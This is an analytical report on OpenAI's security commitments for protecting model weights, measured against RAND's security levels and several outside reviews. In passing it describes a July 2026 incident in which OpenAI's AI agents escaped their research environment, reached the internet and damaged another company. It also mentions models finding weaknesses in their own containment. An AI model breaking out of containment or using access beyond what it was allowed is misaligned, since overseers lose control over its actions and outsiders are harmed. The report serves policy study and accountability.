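*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives a rough estimate of the industry's level. It places OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company, at SL2 in early 2026, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues reasoned that its security would be typical of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 employees. In the scenario, OpenBrain is working hard towards SL3 but is still far from being able to defend against states.

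The estimate was a forecast about OpenBrain, not the result of inspecting OpenAI. It fits the pattern in the table, where OpenAI's documents match much of SL2 and part of SL3. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the documents would look much the same if OpenAI had reached SL3 and chosen not to describe how.

The Hugging Face incident does not settle the question. It showed that OpenAI's research environment had serious weaknesses in July 2026, some of which a human intruder might have used. But the agents started inside that environment, with computing power and tools from OpenAI, whereas most of the attackers RAND describes have to break in first. The agents were most like insiders, and RAND does not expect a company below SL3 to stop an insider.

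### Levels for High and Critical models

RAND does not recommend a security level for any particular capability. It wrote in 2024 that its levels do not imply "what security outcomes are required", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also left that judgement to others in 2026. They see the scale as a tool for working out what it would take to protect a chosen asset from a chosen attacker.

The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, from March 2025, asked developers of the most advanced models to meet at least RAND's SL3 goal or an equivalent. The final version, published that July, replaced this minimum with a Security Goal that each company writes for itself. The change may be smaller than it looks, because every company's goal must cover roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3.

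RAND's definitions also allow a rough inference about OpenAI's thresholds, based on who would want to steal each kind of model:

- **High in biology or cybersecurity:** The obvious thieves are terrorists and criminals. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations and the best-known criminal hackers in the SL3 class, so SL3 looks like a sensible minimum.
- **High in AI self-improvement:** A rival company or a foreign government would gain most from the model. SL3 covers industrial espionage, but a government's intelligence service would call for SL4.
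- **Critical in any category:** States would have strong reasons to try, which points to SL4 at least. If a government made the model one of its few top priorities, only SL5 would be enough.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card supports a higher security level for some High models, because it lists mid-tier nation states among those who might misuse the models. If such states would misuse the models through OpenAI's service, they might also steal them, and many of the world's intelligence agencies are in the class of attackers that SL4 covers.

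If SL3 is right for most High models, the gap between it and Appendix C.3 is moderate. OpenAI would mainly need to add staff screening, strict numerical limits on access, and interfaces that prevent even trusted researchers from copying the weights. It has already described versions of the screening and the interfaces in the FGF. The interfaces would probably cause the most complaints because, according to RAND, popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights.

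The gap is much wider for Critical models. At SL4, a company must keep weights on physically separate systems, control their connections with specialised hardware, and let its security team block changes that researchers or product managers want. RAND doubted in 2024 that an ordinary cloud service could meet these conditions. Several go well beyond what OpenAI has described for Astra.

SL5 is harder still, particularly for a model that the public can use. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that one would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. A public service at that level would need sealed devices that run the model but cannot release its weights, and RAND knew of no one who had built them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for entire SL5 facilities, with one-way data links and components mathematically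 proven correct. The design's limited connectivity and fixed software would be awkward for a company that updates its models every few weeks.

OpenAI could reasonably object that a strict SL5 rule would have kept Astra off the market and denied its benefits to people who defend computer systems. It could also argue that a state able to mount a billion-dollar operation might train a similar model itself. That argument is stronger for a model that rivals will soon match than for one that is far ahead.

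### Two ways the scale may understate the problem

RAND based its scores on what attackers could do in 2024 and warned that some methods could become much easier. Models like Astra are a reason to expect that. RAND's SL2 attacker is one capable person with several weeks and $10,000. Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser suggests that a lone hacker with unrestricted access to such a model might discover zero-days that once took a skilled team to find.

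A company could then follow every measure on RAND's SL3 list and no longer stop an SL3 attacker. Two independent layers may be enough against criminals who occasionally obtain a zero-day, but not against those who can produce several a month. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so attacks could also become harder. Either way, a company's commitment to stop a class of attacker is safer than a commitment to complete a list written in 2024.

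The other problem is that AI companies have algorithmic insights worth stealing as well as weights. These insights are techniques that make AI models better or cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to cover them. They report that between 2012 and 2023 such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A government that stole the latest ones could save years of research, and it would not need to move a terabyte of data, because an employee can give away an important idea in a conversation.

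The experts they consulted rated human spying as the most serious threat to these insights. The main defence is to compartmentalise the work so that few people know the whole method. OpenAI's 2023 framework listed compartmentalisation as a possible way to protect algorithmic secrets, but Appendix C.3 has only a general need-to-know rule and does not mention algorithms. This is a notable gap for models rated High in AI self-improvement.

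### Time to prepare

RAND advises companies to complete one level before spending heavily on the next, but to start early on measures that take a long time to build. Some SL5 measures, such as redesigning data centres, could take years.

OpenAI released its first model with High cybersecurity capability in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical that September. Seven months is enough time to screen staff, tighten access and rewrite some software, but probably not enough to design, build and test the special hardware that RAND lists at SL4 and SL5. OpenAI would therefore have had to start on it well before any of its models reached High.

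## How outside reviewers judged the requirements

Outside reviewers of the Preparedness Framework worked mainly from published documents, and none tested OpenAI's security. Most of those who discussed the security practices thought they were sensible but too general to show which thieves OpenAI could keep out. Reviewers disagreed more about the framework as a whole.

### The 2023 framework

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the 2023 framework passage by passage without scoring it. He found it better than he had expected but very vague in places, and thought it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit.

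On security, besides objecting to the word "might", he pointed out that the framework's cybersecurity category covered models that help hackers, not OpenAI's own defences against hackers. A company could therefore measure its models' hacking skills carefully and still guard their weights badly. He wanted OpenAI to put more emphasis on theft, as he thought Anthropic did.

His argument was partly commercial. OpenAI had the most advanced models at the time, so it had the most to lose, and he called better protection "good business". That is a good reason to harden security before a model becomes dangerous, but a model's commercial value doesn't always match its danger. An old model that OpenAI no longer sells might still help someone make a weapon. A safety rule is most useful in cases like this, where the company has little business reason to keep guarding the model's files.

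### Two readings of the 2025 framework

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, called the 2025 framework clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate", especially for misaligned models. He too based his review mainly on the framework's text, though he checked a few earlier promises against what OpenAI had done.

He thought the practices in Appendix C.3 pointed in the right direction, but he objected that nobody can work out a level of security from principles such as zero trust and least privilege. For example, one company might let 15 people access its weights and another 500, and both could claim to follow least privilege if they said everyone with access needed it for their work.

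Stein-Perlman listed what he would have liked to see, and OpenAI has since published some of it.

| What he wanted | What OpenAI has published since |
|---|---|
| The attackers OpenAI plans to withstand, and those it does not | Who might misuse its models, but not which thieves its security should stop |
| Transparent outside audits, or the results of simulated attacks | The broad types of weakness that its own models found in its containment |
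| Reports of security incidents | A technical report on the Hugging Face break-in |
| A plan for being able to reach RAND's SL5 | No RAND level in its frameworks or system cards |
| Measures that make it very hard for staff to download weights | Multi-party approval, as one example of an access control |

He noted that OpenAI had in the past declined to share information about incidents. The public learned only later that someone had stolen internal messages in early 2023, and that another incident had led Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, to raise concerns with the board. The 2026 technical report was a big improvement, but the break-in it described had damaged another company, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about it. A theft of weights that nobody outside OpenAI had noticed would be a harder test of its openness.

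Mowshowitz was less impressed by the practices themselves. In his second review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he wrote that OpenAI should be doing "most if not all of this already", before it has a model worth stealing, and that many of the High security requirements were not "all that high". He found no precaution anywhere in the framework that OpenAI seemed to be taking at the expense of its business.

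If he is right, reaching the High threshold changes little, because a well-run technology company would already meet most of the standard. The comparison with RAND's levels gives him some support. Of the measures compared, Appendix C.3 fully covers only ones from the lowest two levels.

Mowshowitz knew of no protections that would plausibly be good enough for Critical models, and he wanted OpenAI to say so if it agreed. He also repeated a warning from his first review that a pause has to come before a model reaches Critical. OpenAI partly did this with Astra when it paused some work before it was sure of the rating.

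The two men disagreed about whether the revision was an improvement. Mowshowitz called it "on net like a step backwards", largely because OpenAI had dropped persuasion and its category for unknown risks. Stein-Perlman was glad the unknown-risks category was gone and liked the clearer link between tests and protections. Neither based his verdict mainly on security, and both expected OpenAI's leadership to do what it wanted regardless of the text.

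Mowshowitz went further and wrote that the document "does not commit OpenAI to anything", though he gave OpenAI credit for being open about this. His claim is too strong for Appendix C.3, where OpenAI commits to the sixteen practices by stating that it "will require" them. However, OpenAI can change this commitment at any time.

### Coding what the text demands

In September 2025 Sam Coggins of the Australian National University and five colleagues examined how binding the framework is. Their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, uses affordance theory, which studies how objects make some actions easier and others harder. They coded passages with labels of different strength:

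- **Demand:** the user has to take the action.
- **Request:** the object pushes the user towards an action, but the user can decline.
- **Encourage or discourage:** the object makes an action more or less inviting.
- **Allow:** the object leaves the choice open.
- **Refuse:** the object rules the action out.

In this scheme, a speed bump counts as a request that drivers slow down, and a locked gate counts as a refusal to let them through. Users can work around everything except a demand or a refusal.

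Coggins and his colleagues applied the labels to passages about OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They coded one passage, which lets leadership decide without the SAG, as allowing leadership to bypass risk evaluations and refusing the SAG any power to block such a decision. They coded the board's power to reverse a decision as only a request for the board to intervene.

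They also doubted the committee's independence because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped lead it. They cited a May 2024 announcement for this, but Altman had left the committee that September.

The paper codes no passages from Appendix C.3. It discusses security only when comparing the framework with 24 types of risk in a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and finds that the framework merely "allows" evaluation of security vulnerabilities in AI systems. That result shows that OpenAI does not treat weak security as one of the risks it measures, because the framework treats security as a protection. The paper's conclusion that OpenAI guarantees no mitigation practices is therefore not based on an examination of the security practices.

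Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework cannot force anyone to act because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file." By that standard, even the rule that employees "must" use multi-factor authentication is a request rather than a demand, because leadership could drop it. But no written policy could meet this standard, however specific it was, so the standard can't distinguish a strong policy from a weak one.

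The labels are more useful for comparing wording. The rule on multi-factor authentication would be a demand, "embrace Zero Trust principles" a request, and "may require additional approvals" an allowance. Appendix C.3 would contain a few demands and many requests, which fits Stein-Perlman's description.

The label can also depend on who is affected, and the paper acknowledges that it covers only some of the people involved. Once OpenAI has built a control into its systems, most employees cannot get around it, whether or not the framework is legally binding. For example, a researcher who has lost a security key can't log in, even though OpenAI's chief executive may be able to abolish multi-factor authentication. The important question is then who can switch the control off, which the framework does not specify.

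### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed grades for the security requirements come from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score is a percentage, given with quotations and reasons. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results.

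SaferAI's earlier ratings, from 2024, used all the documents a company published. The new study counts only the frameworks, because they contain promises about future releases, while a system card describes a single release. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

OpenAI scored 33 percent overall, one point behind Anthropic and well above the median of 18 percent. Its scores on security varied much more.

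| What the researchers looked for | OpenAI | Another company |
|---|---|---|
| A description of what security would be enough | 10% | G42: 90% |
| A measurable version of that description | 0% | Google DeepMind: 50% |
| Precise security measures, with evidence that they are enough | 40% | Amazon: 74% |
| Outside verification that the measures are enough | 25% | Anthropic: 25% |
| Outside review of how the company monitors its protections | 50% | Anthropic: 25% |

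OpenAI scored only 10 percent in the first row because it lists security practices without explaining what they should achieve. It got 75 percent, the highest score in the study, for describing what its safeguards against misuse should achieve, so it evidently could have written the same kind of standard for security.

The 40 percent score combines 50 percent for precision with 25 percent for evidence. OpenAI lost marks for precision partly because it describes no measures for Critical models. Even so, the 50 percent looks generous, because only one of the three passages the researchers quote as the more specific parts of Appendix C.3 sets a minimum that an auditor could test. That passage covers employee logins, and the other two cover layered defences and code reviews.

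The study by Stelling and colleagues describes the controls for High models as detailed, whereas Stein-Perlman saw mostly principles. They applied different standards. The study compared OpenAI with companies such as xAI and Naver, which scored zero for their security measures, so OpenAI's list of sixteen practices looks good by comparison. Stein-Perlman wanted to know how secure OpenAI was, and the study's 10 percent score is the one relevant to that question.

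OpenAI's score for outside checks in the last row is comparatively good because the company requires regular audits of its security controls. It got only 25 percent for outside verification because these audits seem to test controls already in place, and the researchers wanted an outsider to check beforehand whether the planned controls would be strong enough.

OpenAI's overall score depends very little on security. The three security criteria, on which it scored 10, 0 and 40 percent, carry about 6 percent of the total weight. If OpenAI had received full marks on all three, its overall score would have risen from 33 to about 37 percent.

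Companies also score well in the study for what they promise, whether or not they can deliver it. G42, an Emirati company, earned its 90 percent partly by promising that criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored attackers would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The researchers suggest that companies with less advanced models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. But Google DeepMind, which builds leading models, scored 75 percent on the same criterion.

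OpenAI got half marks for its promise to halt development at the Critical level, and no company scored higher. It lost marks partly because the promise requires it only to specify protections before resuming development.

METR has compared frontier safety policies too, but it described their common elements and did not score them.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader than SaferAI's study. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, produces it with an independent review panel. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and information sharing. OpenAI received a C overall, down from C+ the previous winter, and ranked second to Anthropic, which received a C+. OpenAI's grade for safety frameworks was C+.

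Security is not one of the six graded areas, so the overall grades don't measure how well OpenAI protects its model weights. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

The institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios published the article on 7 July, one day before OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI's C grade does not reflect that failure.

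### Text, practice and disclosure

The reviews measured different things, which explains some of their disagreements.

| Review | What it measured | Result | Finding on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz on the 2023 framework | Text | No score | Too little emphasis on theft |
| AI Lab Watch | Text, with some past practice | No score for the text | Level of security impossible to judge |
| Mowshowitz on the 2025 framework | Text | No score | OpenAI should already be doing most of it |
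| Coggins and colleagues | Text on governance | No practice guaranteed | Did not code Appendix C.3 |
| Stelling and colleagues | Text | 33% | 40% for measures, 10% for what they should achieve |
| Future of Life Institute | Text, practice and disclosure | C | No separate grade |

Meta and Google DeepMind rank differently depending on what a review counts. SaferAI's researchers counted only promises in the companies' frameworks and put Meta slightly ahead, at 21 percent to Google DeepMind's 20. By their account, AI Lab Watch's wider scorecard gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5. Wider reviews like this one also count things such as safety research and published model reports.

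A review of a company's published text will give a low score to a company that keeps its excellent security private and a high score to one that publishes good rules but ignores them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart without independent audits.

All of these reviews came out before OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, so none covers how the company applied its rules to that model. Their criticisms of the text still apply because OpenAI has not replaced the 2025 framework. However, SaferAI's scores leave out the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where OpenAI describes encrypting weights and screening staff. Counting that document would probably raise the 40 percent score for measures but would do little for the 10 percent score, because there, too, OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers its security should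 stop.

### Would more detail help a thief?

The best reason to keep security commitments general is that thieves could use the details. This reason is stronger for some details than for others.

| Detail | What a thief would learn | Safe to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers the security should stop | How ambitious OpenAI's defences are | Yes |
| Encryption standard | Almost nothing, because good encryption works even when everyone knows the method | Yes |
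| Number of people who must approve a copy of the weights | How many people to bribe or deceive | Yes, if the number is high enough to deter |
| Deadline for fixing known flaws | How long a flaw might stay open | Usually |
| Hard limit on outgoing data | How long a theft would take | Yes |
| Amount of data that triggers an alert | How slowly to copy the files | No |
| Network layout and unfixed flaws | Where to attack | No |

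If OpenAI announced that its High standard should stop crime syndicates but might not stop a leading intelligence service, neither would learn much. Crime syndicates must already assume that OpenAI is trying to keep them out. The announcement would be slightly more useful to an intelligence service choosing between several AI companies, which might target the one that had admitted a weakness. But a capable service studies a target before attacking it, and would learn far more from that than from a sentence in a policy.

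OpenAI could reduce even this small risk by naming only the attackers it aims to stop. Google DeepMind and Amazon already disclose some security details without showing a thief how to break in. Google DeepMind ties its security recommendations to RAND's levels, and Amazon's framework names its encryption standard and the certification of its key-management system.

The last two rows of the table are different. OpenAI is right to keep alert thresholds private, because a thief who knows that an alert goes off at 50 gigabytes a day can copy 40 without triggering it. A hard limit is safer to publish because knowing the number does not help anyone get past it.

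### Lists that go out of date

A detailed list of controls can also become obsolete. OpenAI wrote Appendix C.3 before it had a model that could find zero-days in a hardened browser. A list that was adequate in April 2025 might have been too weak by the time of Astra. With general wording, OpenAI could add stronger isolation and monitoring in 2026 without rewriting its policy.

But a company can also tighten its security without revising a detailed policy, as long as the policy sets minimums. It has to revise the policy only to drop or replace a control, and outsiders would most like to know about those changes. A commitment to stop a certain class of attacker does stay current longer than a list of controls.

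SaferAI's researchers criticised xAI and Google DeepMind for weakening parts of their frameworks without clear justification. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which published extensive reasoning when it withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI included a change log in 2025, but *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* warns that the log is incomplete.

Another argument for flexibility is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals accept weaker protections, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out. The marginal-risk clause in OpenAI's framework already deals with this, but it would work better with a precise standard, because OpenAI would find it hard to announce a departure from a vague one.

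Stelling and colleagues think the right amount of flexibility depends on what a framework is for. Loose commitments help a company that is still learning how to manage a new risk, but outsiders need firm ones to hold the company to account. OpenAI wrote in its framework that putting it into practice requires "internal and external accountability", so it is fair to judge the text partly by whether outsiders can use it for that purpose.

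### What auditors can see

OpenAI's strongest defence would be that outsiders don't need a detailed public text if independent auditors can inspect its systems. An auditor who can look at access lists, try to break in and interview engineers learns far more than someone reading even a very detailed policy. Appendix C.3 requires regular outside audits, and European regulators may have seen a fuller document than OpenAI's public *Frontier Governance Framework*.

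Auditors have to measure security against particular threats, and under Appendix C.3 OpenAI largely chooses them. Passing an audit against foreign intelligence services could require much stronger security than passing one against ordinary criminals, and the public would not know which one OpenAI had passed.

Outside evaluators' findings also have to reach the public. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study promised to let evaluators publish without interference. OpenAI has since made a more promising arrangement for the four organisations that began assessing its alignment, safeguards and monitoring in November 2026. Its published protocols for them cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The publication rules include a period of responsible disclosure, which normally gives a company time to fix a flaw before anyone describes it publicly.

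OpenAI could use similar terms for an audit of its protection against theft. The auditors could report, for example, that ten experienced hackers had tried for three months to copy the weights of a High model and failed, and that the audit had not covered state-level attacks. The public would learn more about OpenAI's security from such a statement than from Appendix C.3, and the statement would not reveal the network's layout to a thief.
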